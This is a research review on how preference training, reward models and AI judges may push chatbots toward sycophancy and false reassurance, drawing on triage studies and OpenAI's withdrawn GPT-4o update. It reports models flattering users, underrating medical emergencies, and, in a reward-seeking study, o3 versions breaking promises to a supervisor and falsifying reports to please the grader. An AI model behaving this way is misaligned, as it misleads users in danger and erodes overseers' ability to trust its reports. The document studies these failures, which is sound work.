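In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most of them near the top of a public ranking, on questions of knowledge and mathematics. To test for sycophancy, they took questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user offered no opinion, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The wrong answer then scored highest in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the reward model. A reward model can therefore favor agreement with a user's mistake even on questions where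 it would otherwise score the correct answer highest.

In another test, they put the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some of the answers. When the correct answer had this preface and the wrong one didn't, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The models also gave wrong answers higher scores without the preface than with it. This could discourage honest advice about danger, which often has to be uncertain, as when a symptom is probably harmless but might not be. However, a bias toward confidence would favor a flat statement that the man is having a heart attack as much as a flat statement that he isn't, so it isn't the same as a bias toward reassurance.

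Fein and colleagues reduced the biases involving length, uncertainty and answer position by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal representation. This did not work for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or had other drawbacks. A bias toward felt safety may be similarly hard to remove, since the same calm sentence can be good advice for one user and dangerous for another.

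Developers can also overcorrect. The oldest of the five reward models favored long answers. Developers of several newer ones had tried to remove that preference, and ended up with models that favored short wrong answers over long correct ones. A crude penalty on reassurance might likewise teach a model to alarm people who have nothing to fear.

Some of these tendencies are stronger in reward models than in people. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, more structured, vaguer, more sycophantic or fuller of jargon, while trying to keep everything else the same. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models. The choices conflicted in 39.4% of cases. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with the reward models'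 choices but −0.12 with people's.

They traced part of this to the training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time, and when only one used a list or similar structure, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward model can learn such a pattern as a shortcut and apply it where people wouldn't. People also saw the features more plainly in the rewritten pairs, which may explain part of the difference.

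Unlike with the other biases, the reward models chose sycophantic answers about as often as people did overall, although their choices often differed on particular pairs. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra examples in which the biased answer lost, the average rate of conflict with human choices fell to 32.5%, but the rate for sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4%.

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a bias in preferences can carry over to a trained model. The researchers took comparisons of job recommendations and changed some of the choices to favor gender stereotypes. They fitted standard reward models to the altered choices, used the reward models to select the highest-scoring answers, and trained language models on those answers. The more biased the choices were, the more often the trained model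 recommended stereotypical jobs. It also became more likely to recommend films by gender, although the training included no films.

The researchers controlled how biased the choices were, so this experiment establishes cause and effect more firmly than tests of finished reward models do. It supports the claims that biased choices shape the reward and that the reward shapes the model's behavior. But because the bias concerned gender, the experiment doesn't support the claim that real raters favor reassurance.

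Gaebler and colleagues also tested a reward calculated from separate rubric scores, and it passed on much less of the bias. The rubric had an item for treating people differently by gender, but none that could favor one gender's stereotype. A rubric for medical advice could offer similar protection if it scored reassurance separately from whether the symptoms justify it, and if the judge could tell when they do.

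### When an AI judge imitates people

AI judges now do much of the rating, and many of them are trained on human choices or tested against them. A judge that imitated people perfectly would choose the soothing answer in 70% of comparisons and produce the same gap of 0.847, including whatever part of it comes from felt safety. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues more generally that judges trained on human evaluations inevitably inherit the biases and inconsistencies in those evaluations.

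A judge that imitates raters can also widen the reward gap. Once it has learned which answer most people prefer, it may choose that answer nearly every time, where raters chose it 70% of the time. If it chose the soothing answer in 95% of comparisons, the gap would be 2.94. With β at 0.5, a model that started out giving both answers equally often would then give the soothing one 99.7% of the time, compared with 84% if trained on the raters' choices. The judge would look more reliable than the raters because its choices were more consistent.

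Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three commercial models used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the sycophantic answer in about 75% to 85% of the rewritten pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Companies have since replaced all three with stronger models, whose rates may differ.

Written principles don't necessarily prevent this, because the reward can depend on which model applies them. Gaebler and colleagues had three open models rank answers under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, and estimated how much each kind of behavior contributed to the rankings. Sycophancy raised an answer's rank with Gemma 3, made almost no difference with Qwen3, and lowered the rank with GPT-OSS.

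Adding more AI judges helps less than it might seem because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judges on a classification task. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are as informative as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ) independent judges, so these nine were equivalent to 2.18. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

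Developers can correct an AI judge for known biases. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a judge's probabilities to match human choices within particular groups of comparisons, such as those where one answer comes from the judge's own model family. This reduced such biases and made the judge better at predicting what people prefer. But because the method aims to match human preferences, if 70% of people prefer the soothing answer to the man with the tight chest, a perfectly corrected judge will give that answer a 70% chance of being the better one.

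## What models learn about risk from text and what preference training adds

A language model learns from a great deal of writing about danger before any rater compares its answers. This writing shapes the starting model (π₀ in the formula for the trained model), while the raters shape the reward. If people write about nuclear power with dread, a chatbot could give alarmed answers about it even if every rater were well informed. The reward model usually starts as a copy of the language model, so associations learned from text can affect the reward too.

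### Predicting perceived risk from word use

A word embedding is a list of numbers, often 300, that represents how people use a word. A program calculates it from the words that appear nearby in a large body of text, so "arsenic" and "cyanide" get similar lists. In *Predicting Risk Perception*, Bhatia (2019) used these lists to predict how risky people consider different things, including things that weren't used to fit the model.

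Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, tested this on a much larger collection, the Basel Risk Norms. It covers 1,004 possible sources of risk, such as vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence. In one sample, 1,506 people each rated 100 of these on a scale from −100 to 100 for how risky or safe they are. A second sample of 2,360 people rated the sources on the nine scales of the psychometric paradigm.

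The prediction for each word is a weighted sum:

predicted risk = *a* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₃₀₀*x*₃₀₀

The *x*s are the word's 300 numbers, and the weights (the *w*s) are the same for every word. The researchers chose *a* and the weights to bring the predictions close to people's average ratings, and penalized large weights to keep the formula from memorizing the ratings. They fitted the formula to nine tenths of the words, predicted the ratings of the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had a prediction for every word. Word2Vec, GloVe and BERT are systems that learn embeddings from text.

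| Basis of the prediction | Share of the variance in perceived risk |
|---|---|
| BERT | 67.7% |
| Word2Vec | 71.8% |
| GloVe | 71.9% |
| Free associations | 74.9% |
| GloVe and free associations | 79.4% |
| The nine psychometric scales | 81.8% |
| The nine scales and free associations | 91.0% |

Free associations are the words that come to mind when people see another word, and researchers can turn these into lists of numbers too. Adding them to the nine scales raised the share to 91%, so word associations capture something about perceived risk that the scales don't.

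Word use also predicts how much people dread a risk. Richie, Zou and Bhatia (2019), in *Distributional semantic representations predict high-level human judgment in seven diverse behavioral domains*, had 49 Americans rate 200 sources of risk on dread and on how unknowable they are. Other participants made 12 other kinds of judgment, such as how nutritious foods are. Across the 14 kinds of judgment, predictions from Word2Vec had an average correlation of 0.77 with people's average ratings, and all 14 correlations were far above chance. This version of Word2Vec was trained on Google News articles, so its training data included any distortion in how the news covers danger.

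### Fear and fact in the same numbers

These results show that text contains enough information to reconstruct most of the average person's sense of danger, but not that a chatbot uses this information when it gives advice. The researchers needed human ratings to find the right weights. When Richie and colleagues tried a simpler method, which placed each item on a line between words for the two ends of a scale, the average correlation fell to 0.30. Developers don't fit language models to risk ratings in this way, although the models may learn the same associations by predicting text.

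The predictions also don't separate how dangerous people think something is from how dangerous it actually is. Cyanide is both frightening and deadly, so a formula that gives it a high score may be drawing on information about how poisonous it is. Hussain and colleagues didn't compare their ratings with death tolls. To show that text carries people's errors, researchers would have to predict the gap between perceived risk and measured harm, such as people's greater fear of nuclear power than of motor vehicles, which kill more people.

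One of their analyses suggests that feelings contribute. Ignoring sign, ratings of words on emotional qualities such as fear, anger and joy had an average correlation of 0.40 with perceived risk, compared with 0.26 for measures of how common or familiar the words are. Text and free associations together captured part of the emotional information that the nine scales missed.

It is less clear whether text conveys dread and unfamiliarity separately. In the Basel ratings, a single factor, closely tied to dread, correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk. Ratings of whether a risk was new or unknown were related to that factor at least as strongly as to the second factor. The two-factor model from the older list of 30 hazards may be too simple for a list of 1,004.

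These figures all describe averages across many people. When Richie and colleagues predicted individual participants' ratings, the correlation was only about 0.5. A model trained on many people's writing would more plausibly learn the common view of a danger than a particular user's view.

### Chat models as survey participants

In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 20 chat models about risk more directly, using a questionnaire on ethical, financial, health, recreational and social risks. It asks how risky an activity is and how likely the respondent would be to do it. The models rated risks to health and morality as far greater than people do, and they also rated recreational risks, such as extreme sports, as high. But their answers about what they would do were often less cautious than people's.

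The scoring treats high perceived risk and low risk-taking as rational, so a respondent who rated every activity extremely dangerous would score well even if the activities were harmless. The prompts also told the models to act like survey participants, so their answers may partly be guesses about what a person would say. Most of the models were from 2022 to 2024, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 2, which companies have since replaced.

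Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested such guessing in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, using survey data from people in four cities who had chosen between lotteries. They gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, each person's age, gender, education, income and city, and had the models predict that person's choices.

To compare the results, they assumed that a payoff of *x* has the value

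*U*(*x*) = *x*^(1 − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

where *r* measures risk aversion. Someone with an *r* of zero cares only about the average payoff, and a higher *r* means a stronger preference for safe options.

| City | Number of people | Their average *r* | *r* from GPT-4o's predictions | *r* from o1-mini's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 64 | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Hong Kong | 997 | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
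| Dhaka | 101 | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Nanjing | 145 | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |

For example, one of the Sydney lotteries paid 20 or 0.5 with equal probability, an average of 10.25. By the formula, someone with the real participants' average *r* would accept as little as about 7.3 for certain instead. Someone with the *r* estimated from o1-mini's predictions would accept 5.6, and someone with the *r* estimated from GPT-4o's would accept 1.7.

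GPT-4o overestimated people's caution in all four cities. The paper concludes that both models were more risk-averse than people, but o1-mini was less so in Hong Kong, which supplied most of the participants. When the researchers wrote the instructions in Chinese, GPT-4o's figure for Nanjing rose from 0.357 to 0.951, further from the participants' 0.130. A stable attitude to risk should not change that much with translation. Predicting a stranger's choices is also a different task from advising someone.

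### Rating a danger and acting on it

A model that gives dangerous advice may have underestimated the danger, or it may have estimated the danger correctly and still recommended too little caution. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two possibilities in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*. They tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 100 people on three tasks: flying a simulated drone through wind and obstacles, assigning patients a level of urgency, and dividing money among investments. In each task, participants rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made decisions, which the researchers sorted into five levels from cautious to aggressive.

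The researchers then estimated each model's average decision across the range of danger ratings. Five of the six models kept the same order, from most cautious to most aggressive, in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the most aggressive with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. Luck is an unlikely explanation, although leaving out a model because it doesn't fit weakens the test. If the orders were random, the chance that any five of the six models would keep the same order in all three tasks would be at most about one in 2,400.

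People ranged from very cautious to very aggressive, while the models clustered near the middle. Sun and colleagues blame alignment, the training meant to make models behave as people want, for averaging away human variety. But a small group usually covers a narrower range than a large one. If people's attitudes follow a bell curve, six people chosen at random would typically span about half the range that 100 people would.

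Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, used a much larger sample of 241 models from 33 developers. In November 2026, Kauk asked them how probable it is that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, a question taken from a survey of AI researchers. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question had a median of 5%, but the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

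Newer models agreed with one another even more closely than older ones. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Nobody can check these answers against past outcomes, as they could with botulism or car crashes. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published polls of experts, and 18% of their explanations referred to experts, surveys or similar sources. A user who asks several chatbots could easily mistake their agreement for agreement among independent judges.

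### Response habits that look like attitudes

All four studies assume that a model's answers reveal something about how it treats risk. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) challenge this assumption in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They gave 56 chat models 29 psychological tests of personality and risk preference that large groups of people had already taken.

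Personality tests often contain statements with opposite meanings, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". On a scale from 1 to 5, a worrier might answer 5 to the first and 1 to the second. A respondent who answers 4 to both shows a habit of agreeing but no sign of being anxious or calm. Half the difference between the two answers measures the trait, which is 0 here. Their average minus the scale's midpoint of 3 measures the habit, which is +1.

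The same idea applies to differences between respondents. If traits explain the differences, respondents who agree more with statements about worrying will agree less with statements about staying calm, so the correlation between the two will be negative. If habits explain them, it will be positive. For worry and related traits, the correlation was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the models. The share of the variation due to habits is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation, which gives 9% for people and 84% for the models. Across the five personality traits, the share was 9% to 16% for people and 81% to 90% for the models.

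Those percentages come from the personality test, but Meyer and colleagues found that models' answers were even less stable on the risk tests. Some of these tests asked models to choose between lotteries. If the risky lottery is always labeled "B", a model that prefers the label "B" can look as if it prefers risk. Across all 29 tests, the more evenly a test balanced its questions, the less consistent the models' answers were.

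A habit of giving high numbers could explain part of what Zhou and colleagues found. Their questionnaire asks how risky an activity is and how likely the respondent would be to do it, with higher numbers meaning riskier or more likely. A model with this habit would rate extreme sports as risky and also appear fairly willing to try them.

The lottery study is open to a similar objection. Song and colleagues always put the risky lottery on the left in Sydney and Hong Kong, and the safer one on the left in Dhaka and Nanjing. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, found that three models chose the first option in 77% to 79% of opinion questions, when chance would give 37%. If the left lottery came first in the prompt, the same habit would make a model look bolder in Sydney and Hong Kong and more cautious in Dhaka and Nanjing. o1-mini's results fit this pattern in every city except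 Sydney. The habit can't explain GPT-4o's results, which were more cautious than people's in all four cities.

Even the stable order in Sun and colleagues' study could partly reflect how models use numbers. Suppose two models make the same decision about the same patient, but one rates the danger at 80 and the other at 60. The first will appear more willing to take risks because it gave the danger a higher rating. If it gives higher ratings in all three tasks, it will appear more willing to take risks in all of them. Kauk's question has no reversed version. Asking some models for the probability that humanity *avoids* such a catastrophe would show whether they answer about 90%.

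Meyer and colleagues' results have limits too. Of the 56 models, 46 were open models with at most 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and at least half of these were small by current standards. The ten commercial models, which included versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude, showed about half as much response bias on average as the open ones. The analysis also compares models with each other, so it can't rule out a tendency that all models share. A chatbot with no stable score on a risk questionnaire could still reliably tell people with a tight chest to call an ambulance.

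### Before and after preference training

These studies used mostly or only finished chat models, whose caution or boldness could come from any stage of training. To isolate the effect of preference training, researchers have to compare the same model before and after it.

Zhou and colleagues made a rough comparison of this kind between OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and its successor, text-davinci-003, which added RLHF. But they compared rationality scores, and the two models may differ in other ways. *Evaluating LLMs as risk scores*, a project of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tested 17 models on predicting facts about people from survey data. Models trained only on text consistently overestimated how uncertain the outcomes were, unlike models also trained to follow instructions. However, "risk" here means the probability of an outcome, and the outcomes weren't hazards.

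Other evidence is even less direct. Huang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Itzhak and colleagues, which found that training models to follow instructions amplifies certain cognitive biases. Such training often relies on example answers, so the finding doesn't isolate the effect of raters' preferences. Meyer and colleagues mention research that used decision tasks to argue that alignment changes how much risk models take. Meyer and colleagues tested only finished models, but their results imply that, unless the tasks balance where the risky option appears, such a shift could be a change in response habits.

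None of these studies measures how dread, familiarity or controllability affects a model's judgments before and after preference training. The idea that chatbots inherit these effects from raters is therefore an inference from the hazard surveys, which didn't involve raters, and from experiments such as the one by Gaebler's team, which concerned gender stereotypes.

A direct test is feasible. Researchers could take one model at three stages, after it has learned from text, after it has learned from example answers, and after preference training. At each stage, they would have it rate the hazards in the Basel Risk Norms for which death records exist, and then fit

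model's risk rating = *a* + *b* × log(annual deaths) + *c* × people's dread rating

The coefficient *c* measures how much higher the model rates a dreaded hazard than an equally deadly one that people don't dread. If *c* is high after the first stage, the model learned the pattern from text. If *c* rises only at the last stage, preference training added to the pattern. Training could also lower *c*, for instance if raters preferred answers with accurate figures. Half the questions should ask how safe a hazard is instead of how risky, so that any tendency of the model to give high numbers cancels out. Ratings of familiarity and controllability could replace dread in the same formula.

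The test could include omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from inaction more leniently than equal harm from action. For example, a parent may refuse a vaccine because a death from the vaccine seems worse than a death from the disease. Researchers could ask the model to choose between acting and doing nothing, where each would cause the same expected number of deaths, and check whether preference training strengthens its preference for doing nothing.

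Even a rise in *c* at the last stage wouldn't prove that the raters' fears caused it, because the reward model also starts with associations learned from text. Researchers could test this by training two copies of the same model, one on choices made by people who dread flying and the other on choices made by people who don't. They could then ask both copies whether to fly or drive 1,000 miles. If the first copy recommended driving more often, the difference would have come from the raters.

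## Trained models that reassure when they should warn

False reassurance can earn approval because it relieves worry immediately, while the harm comes later, where the rater doesn't see it. The man with the tight chest may give the soothing answer a thumbs-up because he feels calmer. If he has a heart attack hours later, he won't come back to change his rating. Among the 1,000 people who sent his message, the five who would die after following the soothing answer could not complain about it, but many of the 950 who would go to hospital unnecessarily after following the urgent answer could. Users' ratings might therefore favor the soothing answer even a day later, which is a problem for any scheme that collects ratings in hindsight.

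Most experiments on approval concern sycophancy, which only partly overlaps with false reassurance. The man hopes that it's just stress, so a model that agrees with him also reassures him. But if a woman is convinced that her headache is a brain tumor, a sycophantic model would frighten her more by agreeing. Experiments on sycophancy can show that approval makes a model less truthful, but whether it also makes the model more reassuring depends on what the user already thinks.

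### Agreement and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2024) made the link between preference data and sycophancy widely known. According to Gaebler and colleagues' summary of the early findings, people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views, and training against a model of those preferences could sacrifice truthfulness. Gaebler's team has since tested the link by penalizing sycophancy in a reward fitted to AI feedback. The trained models became much less sensitive to users' stated opinions, even on topics left out of the training. Both results concern agreement with opinions, not physical hazards.

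The best-known case in a public product is a 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI gives its own account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

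The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had liked it, and their approval helped hide a problem that the same kind of approval had probably helped cause.

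OpenAI has little reason to exaggerate its own mistake. But it changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and fresher data, and reports no test of the thumbs signal alone. The episode concerned agreement, praise and emotional validation, and although OpenAI mentions risky behavior as a possible consequence, it doesn't say how often the model told people in physical danger that they were safe.

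### How people rate flattering advice

Flattering advice can make people's judgment worse and still please them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorse users' actions. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

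They also gave the models 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions. When the models took a clear position, they endorsed the action 47% of the time. Some statements were about self-harm, but the 47% also covers statements about lying and forging a signature, so it doesn't measure how the models respond to physical danger.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being one of the people in the wrong and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not. The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version, in points on seven-point scales.

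| Participants' rating | First imagined dispute | Second imagined dispute | Own dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How right they felt they were | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, the people who asked for advice also rated it, which is the arrangement Schulman asked about. They preferred the chatbot that made them less willing to make amends. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so differences between the participants are unlikely to explain the results.

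However, Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Participants may therefore have disliked the criticism as much as they enjoyed the praise. Each participant also saw only one version, whereas a rater usually compares two. Finally, the disputes involved no physical hazard, and people may more readily accept being told that they might be having a heart attack than that they behaved badly.

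### Lay trust in inaccurate medical answers

A rater who could recognize bad medical advice might still penalize it, even if it was comforting. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether laypeople can recognize such advice. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them too. Four physicians judged the AI answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high in accuracy and 44% as low.

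In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten questions with one answer apiece. They imagined being the patient and rated each answer without knowing who had written it.

| Average rating | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
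| Would seek medical attention (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.42 |

Readers trusted the low-accuracy answers about as much as the doctors' answers. If raters judge answers the same way, accuracy has only a small effect on a medical answer's reward, so tone and comfort can have more influence on which answer they prefer.

However, an answer counted as "low accuracy" even if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes", so some of these answers may have been only doubtful. The physicians also seem to have known that an AI wrote the answers. When six other physicians judged answers from AI and from doctors without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. The doctors' answers were often terse or garbled, and readers found them harder to understand, so they were not a high standard to match.

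These questions concern people's bodies, but few describe an emergency. One asks how a football player should tape his fingers. People who read the inaccurate answers were about as inclined to seek medical attention as everyone else, so the answers did not reassure them into staying home. The experiment shows that lay readers miss medical errors in general, but it does not show that they favor reassuring ones.

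### Emergencies that models rate too low

Studies of triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, directly test whether models give dangerous reassurance. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature that advises people how urgently to see a clinician. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. Each time, it had to choose one of four recommendations: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

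All 64 responses came from four cases describing two conditions. Of the 33 errors, 28 involved an asthma attack and five involved diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in another 128 responses about stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a torn aorta.

When physicians considered both of the two most urgent levels acceptable, ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent one 72.7% of the time, which looks like a preference for reassurance. But 83 of its 128 responses to nonurgent cases were too urgent. Emergencies are at the top of the scale and nonurgent cases are at the bottom, so a habit of choosing the middle levels would make it underrate emergencies and overrate nonurgent cases even without a preference for reassurance.

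Some versions of the cases mentioned a relative or friend who played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this raised the share of responses with a changed recommendation from 3.3% to 13.3%. But only 21 of the 40 changes, counting cases with and without such a remark, were toward less urgent care. A model that went along with the relative or friend would have shifted toward less urgent care far more consistently.

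Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, put the same 60 cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They used one version of each case and varied how the patient wrote and how the model had to answer. These are the error rates for the four emergency cases:

| Patient's message | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low |
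|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Letter, with exam-style instructions | 16.7% |
| Original wording | Prose | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | Prose | 50.0% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | One letter | 20.8% |

Two AI judges converted the prose answers into levels, and every answer they counted as an error fell just one level short. A typical one told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if a home test was bad. A physician who reviewed a sample of answers considered two of these appropriate and safe, and disagreed with the original study's classification of the asthma case as a clear emergency.

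The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. But ordinary users get answers in prose, and prose had the highest rates. An answer that begins calmly and only later says when to call an ambulance might be medically correct and still reassure someone who needs one. Two AI models judged the answers and one physician checked a sample, but no patients read them, so the study can't show how people would have acted on them.

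Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) covered more emergencies and tested newer models in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. In July 2026 they asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing and the lungs, worded as a patient or caregiver would ask them. Fifty of the questions described situations that needed immediate emergency care. Respiratory physicians who didn't know which chatbot had written each answer found that ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 4 of the 50 emergencies (8%), Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 (16%) and Grok 4.1 in 11 (22%). The prompt asked for concise answers, which may have led the chatbots to leave out some warnings, and the researchers chose the questions as a stress test, so the rates don't apply to everyday use.

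Users may get no hint that such an answer is wrong. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) recorded 23 responses that rated a psychiatric emergency too low, and the chatbots expressed high confidence in all 23. They also expressed high confidence in 95.6% of all their ratings. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, there would still be about a 36% chance of high confidence in all 23 errors. The chatbots were probably no more confident when they were wrong, but their confidence gave users no warning of these errors.

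Unlike the studies of flattery, these four studies concern danger to life or health. But they don't connect the errors to approval, because none of them compared a model before and after preference training or surveyed users on which answers they liked.

### Siding with the grader

Training on the reward formula makes high-reward answers more common, so a model can become more reassuring without representing what raters like. A model that also learned to infer what its grader wants could reassure people in situations no rater had judged.

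Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this second tendency in OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. They used versions saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained the copies on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the automated grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.

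The researchers then gave each copy a programming task. The copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but breaking the promise would let it finish the task.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could finish only by falsifying reports, gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also used documents about trivial programming style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the later versions weren't just absorbing all the documents better.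 The increase in siding with the grader was clear on some programming tests and uncertain on others.

These experiments concern honesty and programming, not physical hazards or even praise. The grader was a program that checks code, and the tested versions were not the product that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues warn that the tendency may depend on the setting, so a model that considers its grader while programming may not do so in a conversation about chest pain. If it did carry over, the model would offer comfort or warnings depending on which it had learned to expect its graders to reward. The late version, after all, broke its promise only 9% of the time when the grader rewarded honesty.

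### Missing knowledge, missing context and warmth

A model might wrongly reassure people for reasons unrelated to approval. The simplest is a lack of information about which symptoms are dangerous. This can't explain the GPT-4o episode, because the update had given the model fresher data and the older version was less sycophantic. It also can't explain the o3 results, because the two copies came from the same saved version and differed only in the invented documents.

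Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the triage errors either. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same asthma case 50 times. It recommended emergency care in all 25 prose answers and in none of the 25 where it had to choose a letter. ChatGPT Health noted that a patient's rising carbon dioxide was an early sign of trouble, then discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice, but the relevant fact was evidently available to ChatGPT Health.

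More capable models can become safer even when human approval is part of their training. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy*, an older study of 37 emergency patients, tested two models that OpenAI had trained on human preferences. ChatGPT 3.5 gave unsafe triage advice in 15 cases and ChatGPT 4.0 in eight. The newer version corrected eight of the unsafe recommendations and introduced one.

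Missing context explains some of the errors. In the prose answers that Fraile Navarro's team collected, the models always sent the patient with ketoacidosis to the emergency department when the message included laboratory results. Without the results, they did so in only three or six of 12 answers, depending on which AI judge scored them. About 60% of all prose answers to the rewritten messages gave advice that depended on something the patient still had to check or report, but the tests ended before the patient could reply. A real conversation might have reached the right advice on the next turn.

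But more information doesn't always help. ChatGPT Health rated 56% of emergencies too low when it had test results and vital signs, compared with 47% when it didn't, although the difference could easily be chance. Ramaswamy's team also described a man with suicidal thoughts to it. A banner offering crisis help appeared in all 16 responses when they gave only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when they added normal blood test results, which have no bearing on suicide risk.

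Instructions to be warm are the hardest explanation to separate from raters' approval. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that this training also makes them more sycophantic. Its instructions for rewriting answers were to add empathy, comfort and "sincere reassurance" while keeping every fact the same. A developer could therefore make a model less reliable just by asking for warmth, even if no rater ever preferred a false answer.

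Cheng and colleagues instead tested how warmth affects readers. In their first experiment, some replies had a warm, human tone and others a neutral, machine-like one. The tone made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends, so the endorsement rather than the warmth must have changed their minds. Warmth could still be a reason models give flattering advice.

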